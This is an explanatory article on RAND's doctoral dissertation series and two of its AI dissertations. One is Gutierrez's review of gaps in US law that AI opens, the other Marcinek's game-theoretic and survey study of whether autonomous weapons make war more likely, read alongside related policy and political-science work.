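# RAND Doctoral Dissertations on AI Governance and Military AI

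## What the RAND dissertation series is

RAND is a nonprofit policy research organisation based in Santa Monica, California. It began as Project RAND, a partnership between the Douglas Aircraft Company and the US Air Force, and became a separate corporation in May 1948. It now has about 2,000 staff and annual revenue of more than half a billion dollars, and it works for government agencies, foundations and private companies. RAND also describes itself as "part graduate school", and it publishes its doctoral students' dissertations in a numbered series alongside its other research. At least two of them are about artificial intelligence (AI). One, from 2020, examines the gaps that AI opens in US law. The other, *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), is about whether autonomous weapons make armed conflict more likely.

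Students write RAND dissertations to earn a degree, and a faculty committee approves each one. In this they differ from the reports RAND writes for its clients. RAND publishes both on the same website, so a dissertation looks much like any other RAND publication in search results.

### The school and its names

RAND opened the school in 1970 as the RAND Graduate Institute. It awarded its first doctorate in 1974 and gained accreditation in 1975. The news agency UPI (2002) described it as one of the original eight American graduate programmes in public policy and the country's only doctoral programme in policy analysis at a think tank. The RAND School of Public Policy's home page, *Public Policy Graduate Programs*, still advertises its unusual position. The school has roughly 126 students and offers three master's degrees besides the M.Phil. and the Ph.D. in policy analysis.

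The school's name has changed three times. In 1987 the institute became the RAND Graduate School. In December 2003 RAND (2003) announced that it had renamed it the Pardee RAND Graduate School, after Frederick S. Pardee, who had worked at RAND as an economic analyst from 1957 to 1971 and had just given $10 million. The school kept that name for about two decades. It is now the RAND School of Public Policy, though its doctorate is still called the Frederick S. Pardee Ph.D.

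The school's latest name change came in 2025, probably around the end of March. RAND's newsletter, *Policy Currents*, advertised a master's degree at the "Pardee RAND Graduate School" on 20 August 2024, in *AI Governance* (2024), and ran the same advertisement on 25 March 2025, in *What Do We Know About Microschools?* (2025). By 4 September 2025, in *Want to Change the World?* (2025), it was inviting applications to the RAND School of Public Policy. The March advertisement is weak evidence on its own, because standing text in a newsletter can lag behind a decision, but the history page on the school's website had the new name by 8 April.

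The school changed its name because it had outgrown its old description, and the timing of its expansion also fits a date in 2025. In 2024 RAND opened a second campus near Washington, D.C., and launched a nine-month master's degree in national security policy at both sites (RAND, 2024). The school then won approval to offer a master's degree in technology policy and to teach all its programmes at the Washington campus, and it took its new name afterwards. The accreditor's record, WSCUC's *RAND School of Public Policy*, lists 2025 as the year the technology degree began.

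### Students who are also staff

RAND's website typically lists the school's doctoral students as "Assistant Policy Researcher, RAND, and Ph.D. Candidate, Pardee RAND Graduate School". As assistant policy researchers, they earn their fellowships by working on RAND's project teams, at first as apprentices and later with more responsibility. In 2002, UPI described the arrangement as extensive on-the-job training on top of courses in advanced economics, statistics and modelling.

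Most of the teachers also work as researchers at RAND, which has a research staff of about 950. A RAND careers document describes how these researchers progress from associate to full researcher, with a team to lead, and then to senior researcher. It mentions that they can also teach at the school. The dean, Nancy Staudt, said in an interview with RAND (2026) that the faculty spend the day on policy problems and then come into the classroom to teach students how to analyse them.

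The students' status as staff became a legal question in 2023, when they voted to form a union. RAND argued before the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that oversees union elections, that the students were not employees under federal labour law, and also that they were indistinguishable from its other employees. The board rejected both arguments and found that students were closely integrated with the research staff and contributed to the research behind the analysis that RAND presents to clients. These findings are better evidence about the training model than the school's own publicity, because the board was settling a dispute and had no interest in promoting the school.

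The arrangement affects what a dissertation is likely to be about and who judges it. RAND presents the students' project work as "a foundation for their Ph.D. dissertation". A student who has spent two years on a defence project has met specialists, and perhaps seen data, that a student at an ordinary university would struggle to reach, but has mostly encountered questions that somebody was paying RAND to answer. The examiners may well be colleagues, or people who have led the student's project teams. Student and examiner can therefore be closer than an outside reader would assume, though none of this makes a dissertation unsound.

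### From the committee to the website

After about two years of courses, students who have also completed some of the other doctoral requirements can receive the M.Phil. The dissertation is the last major requirement for the doctorate. According to RAND's standard description, a faculty committee supervises, reviews and approves it. The committee for *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* consisted of Angela O'Mahony (chair), Todd C. Helmus and Justin Grana. RAND's catalogue entry names no examiner from outside the committee.

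After the committee approves a dissertation, RAND gives it a number and publishes it free on its website. The number begins with a code for the type of document, such as RR for research reports, WR for working papers, or RGSD for dissertations. The letters RGSD fit the school's former name, RAND Graduate School. Newer numbers add an A after the code, as in RGSDA319-1, the 2020 dissertation on AI and US law, and RRA3295-1, a research report from September 2024.

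Dissertations and reports appear to share one numbering sequence, so a dissertation number in the three thousands doesn't mean the series contains thousands of dissertations. The numbers also don't include a date.

The publication date can also be misleading. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* was submitted in August 2023, but RAND published it on 9 July 2026, almost three years later. Citing it by publication year makes it look like work from 2026, yet its assumptions about what military robots can do and its findings on Russian public opinion, which are the part most likely to date, cannot be more recent than the summer of 2023. RAND's catalogue entry gives no reason for the delay, and one case does not show how common such delays are. For any dissertation on a subject that changes as fast as AI, the submission date is a better guide to how current the work is. RAND prints it below the abstract,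 in the short note about the degree and the committee.

In that note, RAND states that the author submitted the dissertation in August 2023 for a degree "at the RAND School of Public Policy". Taken literally, this would mean the school was renamed in 2023 or earlier, but RAND was still advertising degrees at the Pardee RAND Graduate School a year later. The simplest explanation is that RAND wrote the note when it published the dissertation and used the school's name at that time.

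### Committee approval and peer review

RAND attaches a short standard statement to its publications, with wording that depends on the type of document. In the statement for dissertations, RAND mentions only the faculty committee. For research reports, such as *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, it promises "rigorous peer review to ensure high standards for research quality and objectivity". In that report, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) surveyed the strategic risks and opportunities of military AI for the UK's defence and foreign ministries.

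Peer review normally means that researchers with no part in a study, and no stake in whether its author graduates, read the finished draft before publication and can demand changes. Members of a dissertation committee, by contrast, have usually advised on the question and the method and have read several drafts. They may know the work's weak points better than any reviewer would, and they have more time to get them fixed, but they are judging something they helped to make. They also have the narrower formal task of deciding whether a candidate has shown the competence that a doctorate requires. A candidate can do that with a model whose conclusions later turn out to be wrong.

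So the peer review of a RAND report offers some protection against a blind spot that author and advisers share, and committee approval offers less. It is hard to tell how much protection peer review offers, because RAND does not specify in its standard statement how many reviewers read a report or whether any of them work outside RAND. It would be a mistake to equate the process with anonymous review at an academic journal. RAND does not promise in either statement that anyone reran the analysis or checked the data.

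Review alone is also a poor basis for ranking the two kinds of document. The British ministries commissioned their report in March 2024, and RAND published it on 6 September. The ministries had asked for a short scoping study, and Black and colleagues presented it as one. They listed "deep uncertainty around AI impacts" among their most important findings and advised revising their list of priorities as evidence improved. Peer reviewers can confirm that such a study is careful, but their approval doesn't make a first survey conclusive. A dissertation whose author has spent years on one model of one kind of conflict may go much deeper into its question, with less outside scrutiny of the result.

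The accurate way to cite a finding from the series is to attribute it to the dissertation's author and say that a RAND School committee approved the work. "RAND found" suggests that the claim went through the organisation's own review process.

### How many dissertations there are, and how many on AI

By August 2018 the school had awarded about 400 doctorates, or roughly nine a year since the first in 1974. These are counts of degrees, so they give only a rough idea of how many dissertations were published.

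The only count of recent publications comes from an independent web project, *RAND Corporation 2020+ Enhanced Modern Era Analysis* (2025). It covers documents from 2020 to June 2025 and includes 42 dissertations among 2,230 items, or 1.9%, while research reports make up 75.9%. That is nearly eight dissertations a year, close to the long-run rate for degrees, but the figure is best read as a minimum. The project started from 2,588 documents whose full text was available in a dataset called AskRAND and lost 358 in processing, most at a step that sorted research from other material. There is no breakdown of the losses by document type, so some may have been dissertations. The count also excludes dissertations that were missing from AskRAND or that RAND had not yet published. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, for example, was still unpublished at the time of the count. Its author had submitted it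 almost two years earlier, and RAND published it a year later.

There is no reliable figure for the share of dissertations on AI. The web project recorded which AI technologies appeared in RAND's documents, but it did not give separate results for dissertations. Even separate results would not settle the matter, because they would presumably count a thesis that used machine learning to study hospital bills as well as one on how to govern AI. There is only a short list of confirmed cases.

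| Dissertation | Dates | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Dissertation on AI and gaps in US law (RGSDA319-1) | Published 2020 | Systematic review, a literature study that follows a protocol fixed in advance |
| *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* | Submitted August 2023, published 9 July 2026 | Game-theoretic model of a confrontation between major powers, with a study of Russian public opinion |

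## Regulatory gaps: the 2020 dissertation on AI and US law

In January 2020 RAND published *The Unforeseen Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Society*, the dissertation of Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez Gaviria, who usually writes as Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez. He examined where AI leaves US law inadequate and whether the country would need new laws to cope, and concluded that for the most part it would not. His is the only known dissertation on AI regulation in the series.

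Gutierrez's study focuses on regulatory gaps, cases in which existing rules are inadequate to a problem that a technology raises. His example from outside AI is in vitro fertilisation, which made it possible for a child's birth mother and biological mother to be different women. Policymakers then had to work out rights and duties that nobody had needed before. A gap can be either a missing law or an existing law that fits badly, and most of the gaps he found were of the second kind.

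### How Gutierrez searched

Gutierrez carried out a systematic review, which follows a protocol fixed in advance to keep reviewers from picking articles that suit a conclusion and to let others repeat the search. He searched four academic databases covering the hard and social sciences and found 5,240 candidate articles. Screening cut these to 241, dating from 1976 to February 2018. In them he found 50 regulatory gaps in the United States, some that already existed and some that scholars expected AI to cause later.

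Gutierrez then classified the gaps by policy theme. He developed eight themes from a 2017 roadmap of AI policy by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Calo's main headings were justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and taxation and the displacement of labour. A theme shows which area of policy a gap is in, but not what is wrong with the rule, so two gaps under one theme can need quite different remedies.

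He also recorded whether each gap came from an AI application, such as a self-driving car, or from an AI method that can serve many uses, such as machine learning. Applications caused gaps more often, and most of the gaps were in federal or state rules.

An AI application usually enters a field that already has a regulator and a body of law, while a technique with hundreds of uses doesn't belong to any one field. Cars, for example, have traffic codes and insurance rules, and medical software has the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Someone who studies AI one application at a time will therefore tend to find old rules that need adjusting.

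### Four kinds of gap

Gutierrez classified the gaps by legal problem, using a scheme adapted from Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar who studies how law responds to technological change. *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, his short Brookings essay about the study for general readers, gives the share of gaps of each kind. Because there were 50 gaps, each share converts to a whole number of gaps.

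| Kind of gap | What is wrong | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The technology is hard to classify, so it is unclear how an existing rule applies | 42% | 21 |
| Targeting | A rule covers cases it should leave out, or leaves out cases it should cover | 26% | 13 |
| Obsolescence | The technology makes a rule irrelevant or unenforceable | 20% | 10 |
| Novelty | The technology creates conduct that needs government action of its own | 12% | 6 |

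Gutierrez's example of novelty is "black-box medicine", diagnostic software whose reasoning nobody can readily follow. The FDA has traditionally validated high-risk medical devices through randomised controlled trials. These trials require a stable product, but an algorithm that keeps learning from new patients may change from one day to the next. The agency also didn't design its procedures for technologies that update daily from large flows of data. Gutierrez thought the FDA would probably have to adapt its standards.

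He illustrated obsolescence with car insurance. In 1988 California required insurers to give drivers with safe records a 20 percent discount. The owner of an autonomous car could have a clean record without ever driving, and the car's software doesn't respond to insurance premiums. If such cars became common, insurers would still have to give the discount, but it would no longer encourage safer driving.

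Gutierrez's example of targeting comes from drunk-driving law. If someone in Colorado has been drinking and takes a fully autonomous car home, and the car malfunctions and kills a person, Gutierrez read Colorado law as possibly making the passenger liable for the death as an impaired driver, despite having controlled nothing. This is over-inclusion, because punishing the passenger does not serve the rule's purpose. Under-inclusion occurs when a rule misses a technology that it would need to cover to serve its purpose.

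Gutierrez illustrated uncertainty with the disputed definition of an autonomous weapon. Copyright is a civilian example. US law protects "works of authorship", which left unclear whether a machine-generated picture could have an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register such a picture in 2018. More than six years later, in March 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an author must be human. The court closed that part of the gap by interpreting the existing statute, without new legislation.

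### From fifty gaps to a verdict on US law

Gutierrez starts from the claim that the review captured the gaps AI causes in the United States. Six of the 50 are novelty gaps, the only kind for which government must make special provision, and even these may only require adapting existing policy, as with the FDA's standards. In the other 44, a rule already exists, and officials or courts can clarify it, redraw its boundaries or retire it. Gutierrez therefore inferred that US policy as it stood was "relatively well-suited" to withstand the social challenges of AI. He found few cases, if any, that called for an overhaul of government.

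Gutierrez classified the gaps alone, whereas systematic reviewers commonly have two people classify the material separately and then measure how often they agree. Some of his cases could plausibly go in other categories. The Colorado example would count as uncertainty if the main question were taken to be whether a passenger is a "driver". A few such disagreements would change the shares, since each gap is worth two percentage points, but not the main result. To make novelty the majority, a second coder would have to move 20 more gaps into that category, which is unlikely.

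The larger problem is that Gutierrez could find only the gaps that scholars had written about by early 2018. His protocol guarded against his own preferences, but not against other scholars' choice of topics. Two of the four cases in his essay concern self-driving cars, then a favourite subject. Legal scholars may also notice uncertainty about an existing doctrine more readily than the lack of one, which would inflate the count for uncertainty. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin, lends some support to this worry. It considers regulating AI as a technology, and not only in its particular applications, and observes that legal scholarship had so far offered little on the question, while computer scientists and technologists had dominated the discussion. If that was still true in 2024, a review of articles from before March 2018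 could hardly have found much about it.

A count also treats every gap as equally important. California's insurance discount is one gap, and so is the FDA's inability to test a diagnostic system that may advise on thousands of patients. A reader could accept all 50 classifications and still think the six novel gaps matter more than the other 44 combined. Legislators face the same difficulty in weighing AI risks, and a count of gaps can't resolve it. In a background paper for a hearing on AI, the California State Assembly contrasted the "concrete, common risks" of automated decision systems with those of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It described the frontier risks as currently speculative and remote but possibly catastrophic, and asked how the legislature should weigh them.

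A legal problem that isn't novel also isn't necessarily easy to fix. California's voters passed the good-driver discount as part of a ballot measure, Proposition 103, which the legislature can amend only by a two-thirds vote and only to further its purposes. An obsolete rule can therefore be harder to replace than a new one is to write. The copyright case shows that even simple uncertainty can take a long time to resolve. Gutierrez's categories describe what is wrong with a rule but give little indication of how hard it would be to fix.

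The newest article in the review also appeared four months before OpenAI released its first GPT language model in June 2018. ChatGPT followed in late 2022. A large language model can write software, give medical advice and answer questions about law, so it is not limited to one application. This weakens the assumption that each use of AI will fall to a regulator who already knows the field.

Gutierrez anticipated part of this criticism. He described his work as a sample of the academic literature, limited his conclusion in the Brookings essay to "for now", and closed by warning that future applications and methods of AI might lead to a different conclusion. This fairly answers the complaint about language models, since he did not predict that the balance would hold. It does not answer the objection about importance. He offered policymakers "reassurance" based on a count, but whether US policy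 is well suited to AI depends on how serious the uncovered problems are, which was as true in 2018 as it is now.

His general view still had defenders after chatbots arrived. In *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, Omaar and Castro (2024) sorted worries about AI by the response each one deserved. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that tends to favour light regulation, they concluded that a few concerns called for AI-specific rules but most did not. They judged policy concerns rather than reviewing literature, so their conclusion is a second opinion, not a replication. It shows that people familiar with language models could still defend his claim about most problems, though by then the dispute had moved to the remaining few.

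### State laws for frontier developers

Several states have since passed laws for companies that train frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. It also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report such incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 was signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

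In Gutierrez's scheme, these laws address a novelty gap, because they created a duty to publish a plan against catastrophic misuse of a model where there was no older duty to clarify. They also place the duty on the developer of a general-purpose system before anyone has put the system to a particular use, an approach that Arbel and colleagues saw policymakers moving towards.

This is limited evidence against the reassuring part of his conclusion. Most gaps could still concern old rules despite three new statutes, and a legislature can pass a law for political reasons where existing law would have sufficed. The statutes also use familiar instruments, since governments have long required incident reports from airlines and audits from listed companies. So the laws don't refute his claim that AI requires no overhaul of government. They do show that lawmakers judged one novel problem serious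 enough to legislate on directly, which the low share of novelty gaps in the dissertation did not suggest.

### What experts expected of such measures

RAND researchers later examined the same area of law to find which measures would make an AI catastrophe less likely. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran a Delphi study with 24 US experts in AI technology and policy. Participants in a Delphi study judge the same questions over several rounds, and between rounds they see how the group answered and can revise their views. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the experts rated 11 categories of legal and policy measures for desirability and feasibility. The harms considered included cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, and loss of human control.

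The experts rated most categories as uncertain on both scales and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They gave the highest ratings to voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and the lowest to mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, and Romanosky and colleagues suggested concentrating on measures that could go ahead without the federal government, including well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from liability when they look for flaws.

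As the experts expected, the new duties came from the states and not from Congress. California's law requires published frameworks and incident reports, which are fairly close to the disclosure measures the panel preferred, although the panel favoured incentives over obligations. Illinois chose mandatory audits, which were at the bottom of the panel's ranking. This doesn't prove the panel wrong, because the experts answered before any of the three laws was in force, and a measure can rank low because it seems either useless or politically impossible. Illinois has shown that an audit requirement can pass in at least one state, but whether it will prevent any harm is unknown, since the first audits are not due until 2028.

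Romanosky and colleagues' report went through RAND's peer review, but its evidence is the opinions of 24 people, gathered once, early in a new presidential administration. It can't confirm or overturn Gutierrez's count, because he asked where the law falls short, while the panel judged which legal tools might work. AI could expose a serious novel gap even if most of the legal tools for closing it are poor.

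### Gutierrez after RAND

After the dissertation, Gutierrez became the Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fellow at Arizona State University's Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law, a post he held when he wrote the Brookings essay. The Carnegie Council's *Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez* places him in the law school's Center for Law, Science & Innovation and lists a podcast of 7 July 2021 in which he and Gary Marchant discussed their work on "soft law". Soft law consists of standards, guidelines and codes of conduct that set expectations but that governments do not directly enforce. His work had moved from rules that courts and agencies apply to voluntary ones, a kind that the Delphi panel would later rank among the most promising.

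He later worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from advanced AI and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The institute's page *Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez* describes him in the past tense as an AI policy researcher there, so he has since left. It credits him with a global database of more than 600 soft-law programmes for AI from governments, nonprofits and companies. According to the page *Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez* from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, he also belonged to two of its expert groups while at the institute, one on AI incidents and one on AI risk and accountability.

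His change of employer does not show that he changed his mind, and the institute still presented the review of regulatory gaps as one half of his research. But his subject did shift towards general-purpose AI systems, which fit least well into a review organised around applications. The OECD's profile *Anthony Aguirre* lists an article he wrote with Risto Uuk and Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, arguing that the European Union could rethink its definition of these systems.

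## Autonomous weapons and the likelihood of war

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* examines whether autonomous weapons make governments more willing to fight. Gutierrez used these weapons as his example of a technology that is hard to classify in law. Diplomats began discussing them at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014, and much of the argument has been about what should count as an autonomous weapon.

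### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Defense Department classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition. The weapon triggers its own strike when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, so the person who launched it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. By that standard, even a landmine is a rudimentary autonomous weapon. A 2017 British doctrine publication defined autonomy much more narrowly. It required a system to understand "higher-level intent" and choose among courses of action to achieve it, and it classed a machine that followed pre-programmed rules as automated.

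These definitions classify the Harpy, an Israeli drone dating from the 1990s, differently. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there until it detects a radar signal that matches one in its library, then dives into the source without anyone approving the attack. Under the American definition the Harpy is autonomous, because the crew chooses the area and the kind of target but not the particular radar. A lawyer could object that the same US policy treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and the enemy radars in one valley might be such a group. Under the British definition the Harpy is plainly not autonomous, since it only compares signals with a list. A ban based on the British definition would not have stopped its sale, and might not have covered any weapon that existed in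 2017.

Some governments and campaigners prefer to ask how much control people keep over a weapon. Article 36, a British disarmament group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, but people interpret it differently. The Harpy doesn't meet this standard if a person must approve each strike, but it could if a commander need only understand the weapon and limit where, for how long and against what it operates. It attacks only radars and runs out of fuel within hours, so a commander who knows the area well might reasonably judge every likely target to be lawful. US policy avoids the word "control" and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which gives commanders more latitude.

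*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* defines autonomous weapons in its abstract as "military robots controlled by AI algorithms" and doesn't mention who selects the target. That definition would be too loose for a treaty, but it suits a study of why wars start, because a leader deciding whether to attack will care mainly about whether machines can do the work of soldiers, how well, and at what price.

### The author and her work on Russia

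The abstract doesn't name the author, who is almost certainly Krystyna Marcinek. Her staff profile at the Center for Global Security Research, *Krystyna Marcinek*, describes her as a doctoral fellow at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, working on a game-theoretic model of how unmanned weapons, including autonomous ones, affect the likelihood that states use force against each other. She was a research associate at the centre, which is part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Before that she worked for the Polish government, including the prime minister's office, the interior ministry and the military, mostly on Russian influence in Poland and the region.

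Marcinek also studied Russia at RAND. Five months before she submitted the dissertation, *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* (Marcinek and Han, 2023) examined Russian plans for military robots. It found that the Russian military wanted machines to replace soldiers rather than assist them, and that its leaders might endorse fully autonomous systems if these became feasible. Russia was a long way from that goal. Its first armed drone had entered service only in late 2020, and sanctions were about to make the necessary technology harder to get.

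RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis* (2020), a commentary on confrontations between the United States and Russia, predicted that Moscow would invest elsewhere instead of trying to match American autonomous weapons. Marcinek and Han, however, saw a growing consensus in Russia that cheap robots might offset an adversary's expensive arms.

### Three ways robots could encourage an attack

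Marcinek used game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do, to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, a competitor of the United States decides whether to use force against that country, based partly on whether it believes the United States would fight. Marcinek found that autonomous weapons could make an attack more attractive in three ways, but she regarded none of them as guaranteed and described their effect on the competitor's incentives as marginal.

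Autonomous weapons could make war more likely in one way by improving the attacker's chance of winning. RAND's commentary reported that US planners expected these weapons to be far faster and more agile than manned ones and to make thousands of coordinated decisions. This speed helps an attacker win only if the defender gains less from it, so the effect depends on which side is ahead.

Robots could also lower the economic cost of war, which matters even if the odds stay the same. The lower cost was much of their appeal in Russia, where strategists hoped for a "relatively cheap but capable force".

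Finally, autonomous weapons could increase the political benefits of fighting. Other researchers have usually described the political effect as a reduction in war's drawbacks. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the human losses from starting a war and therefore its political drawbacks. Both descriptions imply that war becomes more attractive to leaders.

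### A worked example

A simple game with invented numbers, much cruder than Marcinek's, shows how a small change can reverse a decision. Suppose the competitor values control of the third country at 100 and puts its chance of beating the United States at 40 percent, for an expected gain of 40. It expects to lose 55 from the war, and its leaders would gain 10 in political standing. An attack is worth 40 − 55 + 10 = −5. Leaving the country alone is worth 0, so the competitor does not attack.

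| Invented case | Expected gain | Cost of war | Political benefit | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robots | 40 | 55 | 10 | −5 |
| Robots raise the chance of winning to 50 percent | 50 | 55 | 10 | +5 |
| Robots cut the cost of war to 45 | 40 | 45 | 10 | +5 |
| Robots raise the political benefit to 20 | 40 | 55 | 20 | +5 |

Any one of these changes is enough to make the competitor attack, but only because it was already close to attacking. If its losses from war had started at 90, all three changes together would have left the value of attacking at −10. The number of wars robots might cause therefore depends on how many real confrontations are close to the threshold, which this kind of model can't determine.

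The table is also based on the assumption that the United States is certain to fight. If the competitor could gain 80 by seizing the country unopposed, and believed there was a one-in-ten chance that the United States would stay out, an attack would be worth 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 80 = 3.5, even without robots. In this case, a slight doubt about American resolve weakens deterrence nearly as much as any of the changes in the table.

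To remove that doubt, Marcinek recommends that the United States favour technology that improves its chance of success and lowers the cost of mobilising over technology that lowers the cost of fighting. In the example, better American odds directly change the competitor's calculation. If US robots reduce the competitor's chance of winning from 50 percent back to 40, attacking is again worth −5 to it. The American cost of fighting affects that calculation only by influencing whether the United States would join the fight.

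A government has to pay for mobilisation, unlike fighting, before it knows whether there will be a war. Suppose the United States would lose 60 if the third country fell, one warning in five is genuine, and American forces on the spot would deter an attack. Ignoring a warning then means an average loss of 12. If moving the forces costs 15, the Americans will keep them at home, and the competitor can work this out. If robots stationed nearby cut the cost to 8, deploying them at every warning makes sense. Reducing the cost of fighting would change nothing here, because successful deterrence means there is no fighting. It would help only if the United States were unwilling to fight even with its forces in place, so Marcinek's order of priorities need not hold in every crisis.

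Lower costs also affect how a competitor interprets American moves. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* starts from the view that these weapons sharply reduce the human, financial and political cost of force. A government that spends heavily to move an army gives evidence of its resolve, because a bluffing government would be reluctant to pay. The political scientist James Fearon called this kind of signal "sinking costs". If deploying robots costs almost nothing, a bluffing government can do it too, so the competitor learns little about American intentions. Cheap mobilisation is therefore most convincing when the forces that arrive would change who wins.

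### The Russian survey

Marcinek also used a survey to study whether robots would make the Russian public more willing to support a military intervention. In her scenario, robots had no significant effect on support, and moral arguments had the most influence. The survey dates from August 2023 at the latest.

This weakens her claim about political benefits, at least for Russia. If Russians support an intervention by robots no more than one by soldiers, their government gains no popularity by sending robots instead, and would do better to strengthen its moral case for the war. It doesn't affect her claims about military success and economic costs, because neither depends on public opinion.

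But a survey of this kind measures support for a hypothetical intervention. Much of the political value of robots might come later, if the public turned against a long war more slowly because fewer soldiers were dying. People may think less about casualties when reading a scenario than when their neighbours' sons are killed. A government can also benefit in ways that such a survey does not measure, for example by avoiding an unpopular mobilisation or satisfying its generals.

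The survey may also have found "no significant effect" because it was too small to detect one. A survey of a few hundred people would usually miss a shift of five percentage points that a survey of several thousand would probably detect, and the abstract gives neither a sample size nor a margin of error. Russian respondents may also have been guarded. Since March 2022, Russian law has punished people for "discrediting" the armed forces. If Marcinek ran the survey after that date, some respondents may have said they were supportive regardless of the scenario, which would have left less room for robots to increase support.

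Even so, the survey is unusual evidence. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in several countries and notes that earlier experiments relied almost entirely on American respondents. Many also used scenarios with "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated approval. Marcinek asked about military intervention in a country whose government had in fact invaded a neighbour. Her result should lower confidence that robots make war more popular everywhere, but it does not rule out that they do so in the United States.

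### Would cheaper wars be smaller wars?

Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, also expected machines to make conflict more common. His argument in *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) begins with bargaining. Both sides lose from fighting, so there is usually a settlement they would both prefer to war, but they may fail to reach it if they disagree about who would win. Suppose two sides dispute a territory worth 100, and war would inflict losses worth 20 on each. Each will accept up to 20 less than it expects to win by force, so they can reach a deal unless their estimates of one side's chance of winning differ by more than 40 percentage points. If robots cut each side's losses to 5, a disagreement of just over 10 points is enough to prevent a deal. These numbers are also invented, but they show how reducing the losses from fighting can lead to war even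 when negotiation is possible.

Gartzke thought that the resulting conflicts would also be less likely to settle disputes. Adversaries learn from fighting how strong the other side is and how much it is prepared to suffer. A battle between machines can show which side has the better machines, but it shows little about resolve, because neither side has lost much. The losing government may build more robots and try again. He also feared that governments would look for other ways to make war hurt, and would be more tempted to target civilians. That would be a serious harm, and counting wars would not measure it. As he acknowledged, a war without human combatants has never happened, so his forecast is a deduction from theory.

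Both Marcinek's economic mechanism and Gartzke's forecast depend on machines making war cheaper. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) disputes this for the largest wars. It argues from history that when technologically equal powers fight for survival, each escalates in response to the other until they need large numbers of people again. In a recent example, Russia and Ukraine have both used drones on an enormous scale, and their armies have still suffered casualties in the hundreds of thousands. This is a strong argument against expecting bloodless wars between major powers, but it doesn't show that such wars are less likely to start. Leaders decide based on the war they expect, so a government that wrongly expects robots to keep a war cheap has the same incentive to attack as one that is right. *Ghost in the Machine* itself maintains that new weapons have repeatedly encouraged false hopes of controlling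 violence.

There is better evidence for the more hopeful theory that unmanned weapons lead to more confrontations but make each one less likely to escalate. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), a Columbia University dissertation, tested this theory with survey experiments on public and military samples, wargames with military participants, and historical case studies. Drones let leaders launch operations without risking their own personnel, so leaders launch more operations. But when an adversary shoots down a drone, nobody dies, so there is less demand for revenge. Drones can also collect intelligence that helps leaders respond in a more measured way.

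Lin-Greenberg opens with two incidents from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia denied losing any aircraft and did not visibly retaliate. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a Russian pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, sent warships to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. The comparison is useful because the incidents involved the same countries and were close in time, but they differed in more than the pilot's death. The jet was more valuable than the drone, and it was the second loss in two months. Lin-Greenberg also cites the Cold War, when the United States generally refused to acknowledge drones lost to the Soviet Union and China but mobilised on a large scale after North Korea shot down a Navy reconnaissance plane in 1969.

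Lin-Greenberg and Marcinek mostly agree that governments will use force more readily. Lin-Greenberg's evidence of restraint concerns what happens after force is used, and it comes largely from isolated incidents involving aircraft. In Marcinek's scenario, a major power uses force against a third country, where people may well die even if the attacker sends only machines. That country would have strong reason to retaliate. Restraint is more plausible between the major powers, if the United States intervened and both sides lost only robots at first.

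He also studied remotely piloted drones, which are not autonomous under any of the definitions above. The difference hardly affects the argument about casualties, because neither kind of aircraft carries a crew. It matters more for escalation, because people need time to decide against retaliating. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND research report, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A wargame can show that such a sequence is possible but not how often it would happen, and the report recommends further games at the operational and strategic levels.

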